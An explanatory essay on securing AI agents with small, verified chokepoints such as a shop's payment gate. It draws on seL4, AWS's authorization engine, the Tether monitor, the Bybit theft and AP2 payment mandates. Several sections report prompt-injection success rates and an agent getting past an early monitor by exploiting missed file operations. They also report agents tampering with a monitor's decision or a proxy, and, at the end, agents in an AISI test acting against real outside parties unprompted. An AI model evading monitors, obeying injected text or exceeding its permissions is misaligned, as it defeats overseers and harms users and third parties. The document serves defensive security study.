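Suppose software has one serious flaw per 1,000 lines. The payment gate, with 5,000 lines, would have about five flaws, and the shop, with 400,000 lines, would have about 400. If reviewers have an 80% chance of finding each flaw, they have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of finding all five in the gate and effectively no chance of finding all 400 in the shop. An attacker may need only one flaw, so removing most flaws from a large program helps much less than removing all of them from a small one.

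But the gate's own code is only part of its trusted computing base, which also includes an operating system. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines. At the assumed rate, it would contain tens of thousands of flaws, although an attacker who can only send refund requests will reach few of them. Other parts are tiny but just as dangerous. One line in a settings file may let requests skip the gate, and the key that authorizes bank payments is a short string of characters.

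The gate's security also depends on the tools that build it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler can put a back door into a program whose source code is clean, and that the compiler's own source code can look clean too. The shop could therefore spend its 25 hours reading every line of the gate's source code and still run a program that behaves differently from the code it reviewed.

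### What the seL4 proof establishes

A machine-checked proof can rule out flaws that reviewers might miss. A well-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate. As Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the central proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves only as a formal specification allows. Further proofs derive security properties from the specification. One of these, integrity, means that no program, whatever it does, can change data unless the access rules permit it.

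Suppose the shop ran its payment gate and its catalog as separate programs on seL4, and gave the catalog only a capability to send messages to the gate. Hostile catalog code could then send any message, but it could not alter the gate's code or records. The gate would still have to handle those messages correctly, which the kernel's proof does not cover.

The proof covers about 10,000 lines of C, twice the length of the payment gate. For some processors it extends to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that built the kernel. This resolves Thompson's concern about compilers for the kernel, but not for the programs that run on it.

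seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people must still check by other means. The proof assumes that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel properly. It also assumes that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. A separate proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets does not cover leaks through timing, where one program infers something from how long another takes.

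The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of kernel code the proof leaves out, including the boot code, and defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as those for multicore processors. This is the project's own account, but it suggests that the proof works and the remaining risk lies in its assumptions. The shop would therefore need to make sure it was running a verified version on suitable hardware.

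### DARPA's helicopter trial

The US military research agency DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. In 2013 a red team, hired to attack the software, broke into the original version on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Klein and colleagues report that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers then did most of the software rebuilding with the researchers' tools. The helicopter had a flight computer, which controlled the flying, and a mission computer, which handled communications and the camera. The new design ran seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into partitions connected by narrow channels. The engineers rewrote the communications, cryptography and mission-management software in a language that prevents many memory errors. They left the camera software in its own partition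 on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities. Fisher adds in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the researchers used special-purpose languages to generate low-level code for the flight computer, along with statements to prove about that code.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team spent six weeks attacking the new system and failed. The organizers then gave the team control of the camera partition, as if an attack there had already succeeded. The team had all the code and documentation but could not break out of the partition or disrupt the rest of the helicopter. In February 2017 the researchers repeated the test in flight, with people on board.

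This is strong evidence for the proposal because the attackers started inside the untrusted part. But DARPA overstates the result when it says that mathematics guaranteed the attackers would stay there. Klein and colleagues, who built much of the system, say that the connection between their proofs and the security analysis of the whole vehicle was still informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) also presents an attack model as a threat to the HACMS approach.

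The trial is also weaker evidence for leaving most software alone. The researchers first secured a small quadcopter, and they rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code to do it. A helicopter's software also has a fairly stable structure, whereas AI changes the shop's software every day. Klein and colleagues expect diminishing returns from their method if the structure changes while the system is running, or if security depends on too many trusted components or very large ones.

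Even with the camera contained, an attacker who controlled it could send false data to the mission-management software, so that software had to check what it received.

### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a chokepoint that handles far more traffic. Whenever a customer's program makes a request, such as to read a file, an authorization engine checks it against the customer's access rules and allows or refuses it. AWS says every request passes through this engine, at more than 1.2 billion a second. An error that affected one request in a billion would occur about 100,000 times a day.

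Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how they spent four years replacing the engine with a verified one:

1. They studied the old engine and wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved 52 statements about the specification, such as that a rule forbidding access always overrides a rule allowing it.
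2. They wrote a faster version of the engine in Dafny and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification.
3. They built a compiler that turned this version into 3,303 lines of readable Java, so that engineers who did not know Dafny could review it.
4. They ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests and compared the answers, without letting the new engine decide anything.

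The last step exposed seven mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification and none by the proofs or the tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the specification simple, but the old engine used them and sometimes reached a different decision. The new engine would have surprised customers even though its code matched its specification.

After the team fixed these problems, the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ live requests. Amazon put the new engine into service in 2024, and it makes decisions about three times as fast as the old one.

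Testing still covers what the proofs leave out. The team did not prove its compiler correct, and random tests found several bugs in it. The proofs also assume that the team described the standard Java libraries accurately. If the requests were independent and typical, 10¹⁵ answers matching the old engine's rule out an error rate above about three in 10¹⁵ with 95% confidence. At a billion requests a second, that could still mean one error every four days. The comparison also cannot reveal a mistake that both engines make.

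Amazon used a method that takes less work for Cedar, its language for writing access rules. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the developers proved security properties about a model of Cedar, wrote the production code separately by hand, and used random tests to check that the two agree. Both the proofs and the tests uncovered subtle bugs before release. *Cedar* reports that two AWS access-control services use the language. Chakarov and colleagues argue that their method gives more assurance that the running code matches its specification, because Cedar relies on tests for that.

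Proofs are long compared with the code they verify. The Amazon team wrote roughly five lines of specification and proof for each line of the engine, and the first version of seL4 needed about 20. At those ratios, the payment gate would need 25,000 to 100,000 lines. AI can now write much of this, but people still have to judge the specification.

### A verified monitor for AI agents

An authorization engine like Amazon's receives requests in a fixed format, but an AI agent with a command line is harder to check because a short command can start a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that evaluates commands by their effects.

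When an agent proposes a command, Tether runs it on a disposable layer over the computer's files and holds back its network requests. Tether records the command's calls to the operating system and uses them to identify actions such as copying or uploading a file. It checks these actions against a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both the changes and the requests.

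Tether also tracks where data came from. Suppose the shop's repair agent uploads a harmless status report, which the policy allows. It then copies the customer list into the report and tries to upload it again. Tether blocks the second upload because the report now carries the customer list's label.

The researchers tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents, some harmless and some containing an attack. They compared it with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which an AI model reviews commands.

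| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace and interpret every action. The researchers excluded runs that used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail. This is a serious gap for a shop that keeps its orders in a database. The researchers also refined their policy using benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

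For this policy, the researchers proved seven safety properties, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs cover any sequence of actions, but only as Tether interprets them, and the code that interprets them has not been proved correct. An AI agent told to get past an early version succeeded in 40% of attempts because that code missed some file operations. A proved policy may therefore offer little protection if the code that feeds it information is wrong. The agent's success rate fell to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps.

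### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 a Chinese state hacking group known as Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, including US federal agencies. The group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove who a user is, and Microsoft's email service accepted them as genuine. TechTarget (2024) describes the findings of the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the intrusion.

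According to the Board's report, Microsoft issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's software allowed tokens signed with the key to open business and government accounts as well. Microsoft could not determine how the group obtained the key.

The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* reports that the department detected suspicious email activity on June 15, 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

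Proving the token-checking code correct might have caught the confusion between consumer and business accounts, if the specification had included that distinction. It would not have stopped the group from forging tokens for consumer accounts, because such a proof must assume the key is secret.

The shop can reduce this risk by keeping its signing key in a hardware device that signs tokens but never reveals the key. It can also replace the key every month and use different keys for login and refunds. For the most dangerous operations, the gate can check each token against the issuer's records. A forged token would then fail even with a valid signature, but the gate would stop working whenever those records were unavailable.

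### Designs that assume the gate is safe

Several designs for securing AI agents assume that attackers cannot compromise the chokepoint itself. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga assumes this of the components that make and enforce decisions, the evidence store and the key management systems, and explicitly excludes protecting them from the design's goals. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) proposes a small kernel that records everything an agent does, but assumes that the kernel's code is correct and that no attacker has full administrative control of the computer. Sistla and colleagues likewise exclude attacks on the operating system kernel and sandbox escapes.

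These assumptions are reasonable for studying what a gate can achieve when it works, but the results are not evidence that it will work. Muruaga's design stopped all the tested data theft on AgentDojo, but that does not show what would happen if an attacker took over the gate. In another test, the system rejected an authorization signed with the wrong key. That test does not cover an attacker who has a real key, as Storm-0558 did.

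Some agent products do not isolate the gate well enough to justify the assumption. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents it governs, so hostile code that gets into that process may be able to interfere with the engine. Microsoft acknowledges this and describes the toolkit as application-level governance. Zou and colleagues are promoting a rival design, but Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in Codex CLI, which stored its monitor's decision where the agent could change it. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents compromised a package proxy that was supposed to limit what they could reach.

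The assumption also covers all six parts of Muruaga's trusted base, including the identity provider and the service that handles approvals. If each part has a 99% chance of going a year without being compromised, and the risks are independent, there is a 94% chance that all six will. The shop can make the assumption more plausible by running the gate on a separate machine that the repair agent can't access, and by having someone outside the project attack the gate.

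### AI searches for flaws

AI is making flaws in trusted components easier to find. When Anthropic had Claude verify 123 open-source libraries, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and a payment gate may well depend on libraries like these. AI could also find flaws in the cryptography a gate relies on. If an AI system found a way to forge an old kind of digital signature that the shop's gate still accepted, the gate would become less secure even though nobody had changed its code.

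Better searching for flaws helps the owner of a small gate more than the owner of a large program. Suppose AI raises the chance of finding each flaw from 80% to 95%. The chance of finding all five flaws in the payment gate rises from 33% to 77%. About 20 of the 400 flaws in the rest of the shop's software would remain. This strengthens the case for small chokepoints, but only if the shop searches first and fixes what it finds, because attackers can use the same tools.

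A shop that rushes out a repair for its payment gate has less time to test it or release it in stages, and the CrowdStrike outage showed how much harm one bad update can do. If AI finds flaws faster, the shop will more often have to choose between repairing a flaw quickly and testing the repair carefully.

Verification can slow an urgent fix. While Amazon's team was building its engine, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, often for reasons unrelated to the change, and repairing the proofs delayed some deployments by up to 14 days. The team later reduced the number of fragile proofs from 41 to four. A shop that learns of a flaw in its payment gate may not be able to wait two weeks. It could switch off the affected kind of refund while it tests the fix, which would inconvenience some customers without exposing everyone's money.

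### The cost of a single point of failure

A chokepoint can also do harm by stopping. Muruaga's system refuses every action if it cannot reach the store where it records evidence. This prevents unrecorded actions, but a fault in the store halts all the agents' work.

Running a second copy of the gate helps if the copies fail independently. If each works 99.9% of the time, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year, compared with almost nine hours for a single gate. But identical copies have the same flaws, so a bad update or an unexpected request that crashes one will probably crash the other, and if one wrongly approves a request, the other will too.

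The shop could instead build two different gates and require both to approve a refund. An attacker would have to get past both, but refunds would stop whenever either gate was down, which would be about 17 hours a year. The security benefit might be small if AI wrote both gates, because the agents that Wu and colleagues tested often failed on the same tasks. Two gates make more sense for large refunds, which customers can wait for, than for the login, because the shop loses sales whenever customers cannot log in.

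The shop also needs a limit that still applies if an attacker controls the payment gate. The attacker could ignore the gate's own $40,000 daily limit on refunds. If the bank enforces the same limit on refunds from the shop's account and will not raise it at the gate's request, the attacker can take at most $40,000 a day until someone notices.

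## Valid requests that should have been refused

A chokepoint can work exactly as specified and still approve a harmful request. The fifth premise is that the chokepoint can distinguish proper requests from improper ones, even though untrusted software sends both. This is difficult because much of the information it relies on comes from that same software.

### Three questions at the gate

When a request for an $80 refund reaches the shop's payment gate, the gate may have to answer three questions:

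1. Who is asking? Authentication answers this by checking a password, key or token.
2. May they do it? Authorization answers this by comparing the request with the sender's permissions.
3. Is this what the responsible person wants? The shop's owner wants to repay customers who are owed money, and nobody else.

Software can check who sent a request and whether the sender has permission to make it. Whether the request should be granted also depends on what a person intended and on events outside the computer, such as whether a customer returned a kettle. A gate that checks only identity and permission will stop strangers and programs that exceed their permissions. It will still let through a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its own permissions) and an honest clerk who enters the wrong order number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a similar point about signed documents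 and code. A valid signature shows where they came from, but not that they are safe or correct.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest reported theft of its kind. Five days later, the FBI blamed North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which stays offline except when its owner moves funds. At least three people had to approve each transaction, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. They reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, an outside wallet provider.

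The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that the signers were making a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. The official account comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), through which 11 countries track violations of sanctions on North Korea. The attackers had altered Safe's web page to show the signers the transfer they expected, but the request the signers approved gave the attackers control of the cold wallet.

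The right people had signed, and they had the authority to sign. Of the three questions, only the third had the wrong answer. By September 2025 the thieves had converted all the money into ordinary currency.

The security firm Sygnia had traced the attack to Safe's systems and found no break-in at Bybit itself, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. This contradicts part of an analysis that the security firm Trail of Bits published four days after the theft, *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which attributed the theft to malware on the signers' own devices. But the analysis also identified a problem that does not depend on where the malware was. The signers' hardware wallets, small devices that hold a signing key, did not show them the full meaning of what they were signing.

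An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* put more of the responsibility on the signers, who approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. They could also have recalculated the transaction's digital fingerprint on a separate computer and compared it with the one on the hardware wallet, as Trail of Bits recommends. Still, a procedure that requires people to compare long strings of characters before every routine transfer is likely to fail eventually.

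Adding signers might not have helped. In July 2024 the Indian exchange WazirX lost $230 million in a transaction that carried four signatures, three from its own staff and one from a separate company. Investigators found no evidence that attackers had compromised the three WazirX signers' devices, and MSMT reports that researchers suspect someone manipulated the requests the signers received.

If each of three signers has a 90% chance of noticing a false request, and their chances are independent, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 times. But if they all rely on the same web page and an attacker controls it, they will probably all miss it, and a fourth signer using that page probably would too.

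### Showing people what they sign

Security engineers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign". It requires that the signature cover exactly what the person saw, that the display show everything important in terms the person understands, and that the software that prepared the request be unable to change the display. Safe's altered page failed the first and third requirements, and the hardware wallets failed the second.

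A trusted display is a screen that meets these requirements, usually because a small, separately protected program controls it. Suppose Maria, the shop's clerk, has to approve a $900 refund. The refund page sends the request to a separate device, which shows her the amount, the order number and the last digits of the card. If she approves, the device signs those details. If the refund page then changes $900 to $9,000, the signature no longer matches and the payment gate rejects the request. This check works even if the refund page is full of bugs, but it adds the device to the trusted computing base.

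This works well for a refund, where the important facts fit on a small screen, but badly for a request to install 3,000 lines of new code or replace the program that controls a wallet. Even if the device showed such a request accurately, the signer might not understand it.

The gate can handle some of these cases without relying on anyone to understand the request. Trail of Bits suggests delaying large transfers so that someone has time to intervene, or restricting where the funds can go. A restriction on destinations must also cover changes to the restriction itself, because whoever controls a wallet may be able to remove its limits, and the Bybit signers had handed over control of theirs.

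### What a passkey proves

Passkeys answer the first question well, at least at the moment of login. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The website holds the public key, and the user's device or password manager holds the private one. To log the user in, the device signs a random challenge from the site, along with the site's address as the browser reports it. If a thief lures Maria to a copy of the shop's site, her device will not use the shop's passkey there because the address is different, and she has no password to type in by mistake.

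After Maria logs in, the site gives her browser a session token so that she doesn't have to sign in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token may be able to act as Maria until it expires, without her passkey. This weakness contributed to the Bybit theft. According to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, the attackers got past Safe's multi-factor login by using already active session tokens.

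The shop can require a fresh passkey signature before each large refund, which makes a stolen session less useful. But an ordinary passkey signature does not include the amount, so a hostile page could show Maria one refund to confirm and then submit another. A web specification called Secure Payment Confirmation addresses this for purchases. The browser itself displays the payee and the amount, and the passkey signs both.

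None of this helps when a dishonest complaint has misled the refund agent, because the agent's request still carries genuine credentials.

### One amount and one payee

European law has required a similar safeguard for online payments since September 2019. Banks must generally use strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof: something the customer knows, something the customer has, and a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also apply to one amount and one payee, a requirement known as dynamic linking. Suppose a customer in Germany buys a kettle from the shop for €80:

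1. The bank shows the customer the amount and the shop's name.
2. The customer approves the payment, for example with a fingerprint on a registered phone.
3. The approval produces an authentication code that is specific to €80 and to this shop.
4. The bank accepts the code only for that payment. If hostile software changes the amount or the payee, the code becomes invalid.

The rule also requires banks to protect the information the customer sees during these steps, which means providing something close to a trusted display. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but it has a long transition period and the existing rule still applies.

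Dynamic linking would stop a hostile shop page from turning an €80 payment into an €800 one. It does not cover the goods or the delivery address, so the same page could send the order to a stranger. It also does not protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, because the customer intends to approve the amount and payee on the screen. Some payments are exempt, including many online payments of up to €30.

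### Signed mandates for AI shoppers

Someone who sends an AI agent shopping may not be available to approve the amount and the payee. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to deal with this. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money.

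Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy a kettle for at most $80 while the customer is asleep. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits but do not yet name a particular purchase. One describes the kettle, and the other sets the $80 budget.
2. A trusted surface, AP2's term for a trusted display, shows the customer these limits. The customer approves them, and the surface signs the mandates.
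3. The agent chooses a kettle. The shop signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this purchase. Each contains a fingerprint of the shop's checkout, so nobody can reuse the mandate for a different cart.
5. The customer's wallet provider compares the payment mandate with the budget and issues a payment token. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the customer's limits on the goods.
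6. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the customer is present, they approve the finished cart on the trusted surface, and the agent does not need to sign for it.

The design treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires that ordinary, predictable code check the mandates, and it forbids language models in the trusted surface. This makes the surface more predictable, but it can still display the wrong price. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists faithful display as a separate security requirement.

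AP2 is still at an early stage. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases with nobody present. That month, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, where a working group will develop it alongside a Mastercard framework, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own. They identified 48 threats and rated eight high-risk in at least one arrangement of the system.

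The card industry is working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has published a draft framework for payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized the agent to do.

### What happened when researchers tested agent payments

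In tests, AP2's signatures remained valid while the agents made bad decisions. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2 and asked it to find basketball shoes. A dishonest merchant got its product ranked first in all ten trials. A dishonest user obtained someone else's data in two of another ten trials. The trials were few and covered only one task and one model.

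*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test of version 0.2, in which misleading text from merchants caused three kinds of failure. The agent looked up another user's payment details in 90% of 50 trials. In 56% of 50 trials, its cart differed from what the merchant had displayed, and in 73.3% of 90 trials with a newer model, it picked a more expensive product than the user needed. The researchers had improved their attacks over several rounds, raising the first two rates from 32% and 14%, so the final figures show what a persistent attacker can achieve, not how often ordinary purchases go wrong.

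Failure rates varied widely by model. In the test with the more expensive product, they ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, compared with 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Newer models may do better, but Google's larger models were not reliably safer than its small ones, and a shop cannot choose which model its customers' agents run on.

Louck and colleagues also examined which checks would have stopped the bad purchases. AP2 lets a user limit the payees and the price, but Google's sample agent for purchases with a person present leaves these limits empty. The researchers applied such limits to bad outcomes they collected from 27 models. They also built a check that compares the cart with what the merchant displayed.

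| What went wrong | Limits on payee and price | Comparison with the merchant's listing |
|---|---|---|
| The money would go to someone else | Blocked all 634 | Blocks it |
| The price rose above the listed one | Blocked all 534 | Blocks it |
| The cart gained an unlisted item at the same total | Allowed all 597 | Blocks it |
| The agent chose a more expensive product at its listed price | Blocked all 567 with a tight limit but not with a generous one | Allowed all 68 in a separate test |

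The first three problems leave evidence in the cart, so fixed rules can find them. In the last case, the product, price and payee are all genuine, and the only problem is that the customer would have preferred something else. This is good evidence for a narrow version of the fifth premise, that a gate can reliably catch requests that conflict with a trustworthy record but will pass those that conflict only with someone's unrecorded wishes.

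For the remaining cases, Louck and colleagues ask the user to confirm any purchase that costs more than the cheapest suitable product. This rule flagged all 68 bad purchases. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, all where the user had not stated a budget. It would miss a product that a dishonest merchant promoted at the lowest price. The researchers also acknowledge that the rule depends on users reading the question instead of approving automatically.

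### Asking a person

People may not read such questions carefully, given NIST's warning about approval by reflex and the 93% approval rate for one company's coding agent.

People who approve almost every request may still be careful, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A perfectly careful person approves 980 of them, or 98%. Someone who never reads anything approves 100%. The two rates are close, but the second person has let through all 20 harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that people approve is a more useful measure. The shop can estimate it by occasionally sending Maria a refund request it knows is false, with the gate set to block the payment if she approves it.

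Fewer requests would also give Maria time to think. The shop makes about 250 refunds a day, and spending 30 seconds on each would take her about two hours. If the gate could approve the straightforward refunds and send her only ten unusual ones, she could spend 12 minutes on each in the same two hours. She could check the payment record, look for the returned parcel or call the customer. Refusing requests would also become a normal part of her work.

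The wording of the approval prompt also matters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats human error as something a secure design has to plan for, since a person may approve a harmful program without understanding the prompt. Maria would have a reason to stop if the prompt read "Send $900 to a card that did not pay for this order?" instead of "Allow refund agent to call the payment service?", which gives her almost no information.

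A second person can catch a careless or dishonest first one, but only by checking something different. If both look at the refund page, they have the same weakness as the Bybit signers. The shop would do better to have Maria check the customer's complaint while a colleague checks the bank's record on another device. Both must also know they are expected to decide independently, or each may assume the other has checked.

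An AI model can review every request without getting tired, but its mistakes are harder to predict. In the tests by Sistla and colleagues, Claude Code's AI reviewer missed 8.4% of attacks with its default rules. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. Text that misleads the first model may also mislead the reviewer, and attackers have defeated both in the same attack by targeting each separately. In 13 trials by Louck and colleagues, the premium version of Google's consumer assistant detected the manipulation once and followed the misleading text 11 times.

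A reviewing model is therefore most useful if it can refuse requests the gate would allow but can never approve requests the gate refuses. The shop could let the model choose which refunds Maria checks. Flagging a genuine refund would take a few minutes of her time, and the gate's fixed rules would still apply to any false one the model missed.

### The altered order record

The shop's payment gate refuses any refund that exceeds the price of the order or goes to a card that did not pay for it. Suppose a customer buys a mug for $20. Faulty or hostile code in the unverified layer then changes the order record to a $200 coffee machine, marks it as returned and requests a refund. The gate's code works correctly and finds that the amount and the card both match the altered record, so it pays out $200 that the shop does not owe.

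The shop can easily fix part of this. The gate makes every charge, so it can keep its own list of what each card paid instead of relying on the order record. It would then refuse the $200 refund because the customer paid only $20. This takes some extra storage and code, but the gate no longer has to trust the unverified layer about the amount or the card.

The gate would still approve a $20 refund for a mug that was never returned, because it has no returns records of its own. The shop could give the warehouse a scanner that signs a message whenever a returned parcel arrives, and the gate could require that message before paying. The refund agent cannot forge the message without the scanner's key. But the scanner would then be part of the trusted computing base, and its message proves only that someone scanned a label. A warehouse worker would still have to open the box to confirm that the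 mug is inside.

Each independent record lets the shop detect another kind of false request, but the shop must also protect that record. That extra work is reasonable for facts that decide thousands of refunds, such as what a customer paid. It makes less sense for unusual cases, and records alone cannot settle some decisions. A courier's log can show that a parcel arrived four days late, but someone at the shop has to decide whether the customer deserves $10 for the inconvenience.

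The owner can leave small refunds to the refund agent and rely on the daily limit to cap the losses from its mistakes. If a business customer asks for $5,000 back, the owner can call the customer on a phone number that the refund agent did not supply.

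## How often AI agents exceed their permissions

The shop's refund agent might send the payment gate an improper request because a thief misled it, or because it took a shortcut on its own. The gate must handle both cases, but researchers mostly study them separately. Published failure rates range from zero to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up the tests and what they counted as a failure.

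### Permission and purpose

Privilege escalation usually means gaining permissions beyond those granted. Ji and colleagues define it more broadly for AI agents, counting any action outside the smallest set that would fulfill a request, even if the agent's account allows that action.

Suppose Maria asks the refund agent to repay $80 on order 5120. T_q might contain two actions: looking up that order and asking the gate for one refund of $80. The definition covers the details of each action, so a $90 refund on the same order is outside T_q, and so is reading another customer's order, even if the agent's account permits both.

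This is close to what the shop's owner cares about, because an agent can do a lot of damage without exceeding its formal permissions. But it is hard to measure. Nobody writes out T_q for real work, and an agent that looked up the order twice to be safe would break the rule. Researchers therefore count something narrower, such as whether an attacker achieved their goal or whether the agent did something the testers had prohibited.

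### Agents under attack

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to working software for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files, rather than the simplified imitations used in many security tests. Their test environment, GrantBox, offers 122 tools that need sensitive permissions.

A language model wrote 100 harmless requests, which needed between five and six tools each on average. It also wrote 50 hijacking requests, which aimed to steal or destroy data, disrupt servers, tamper with someone's work or use up resources. The researchers ran each harmless request five times, each time with a randomly chosen hijacking request planted in it as a prompt injection. That made 500 attacks on every combination of model and agent design. One of the two designs picks each tool after seeing the result of the last one,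 while the other writes a complete plan before it starts.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, step-by-step agent | Attacks that succeeded, agent that plans first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning first helped three of the four models, but much less than it does in CaMeL, where separate software makes the agent follow its plan. In GrantBox, the plan only guides the model. The models often asked for confirmation before causing irreversible damage, but attempts to destroy data still succeeded 73% to 93% of the time against the agents that planned first.

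Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to hijack because they follow complex instructions better, but four models are too few to establish this. The models' ranking also changes with the agent design. DeepSeek-V3 resisted hijacking best of the four when it worked step by step and worst when it planned first.

The shop should not expect 85% of attacks on its own agents to succeed. The models tested are now old, and the researchers added no defenses because they wanted to measure the models' own caution. The sample is also narrow, since the 500 attacks in each setting reuse 50 hijacking requests about ten times each. When Xu and colleagues ran unprotected agents on the AgentDojo benchmark, only 16.7% of attacks succeeded, although most of their models were small. The attacks, tasks and models all differed between the two studies, so no single difference explains the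 fivefold gap.

These rates apply only once someone attacks, so the shop's losses also depend on how often attacks arrive. Suppose the shop handles 250 complaints a day and one in 10,000 contains planted text. An attack then arrives every 40 days on average. At GrantBox's overall success rate of 84.8%, one succeeds about every 47 days, and at 16.7% one succeeds about every 240 days. But a thief whose first attempt works will probably send more, so attacks would become more frequent.

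An August 2026 study found that all six coding tools it tested treated low-authority text as high-authority instructions.

### SEAgent's perfect score

Defenses can reduce these rates sharply. Ji and colleagues' labeling system, SEAgent, blocked every attack in their tests. The tests covered planted text, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and agents acting as confused deputies for other agents.

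SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defense that gives each tool its own isolated model, completed up to 34% fewer. It also raised false alarms up to 20% of the time on tasks that needed several tools. When several agents worked together, SEAgent raised the share of goals they achieved by as much as 10.7% and used over 38% fewer tokens.

The two attack benchmarks behind these results, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, date from 2024, so they don't include the attacks a determined attacker would design to beat SEAgent. Ji and colleagues make the same point about older defenses, which looked strong until attackers adapted to them. In a simulated smart home protected by one of these defenses, a guest's message could still get the agent to open the front door.

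SEAgent also explicitly assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier, that an agent working alone is trustworthy (although outside agents in a group may not be), and that agents do not escalate their privileges unless an attacker prompts them to.

### Agents that nobody attacked

The last of these assumptions failed in July 2026, in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. In ten of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the test, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total.

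| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

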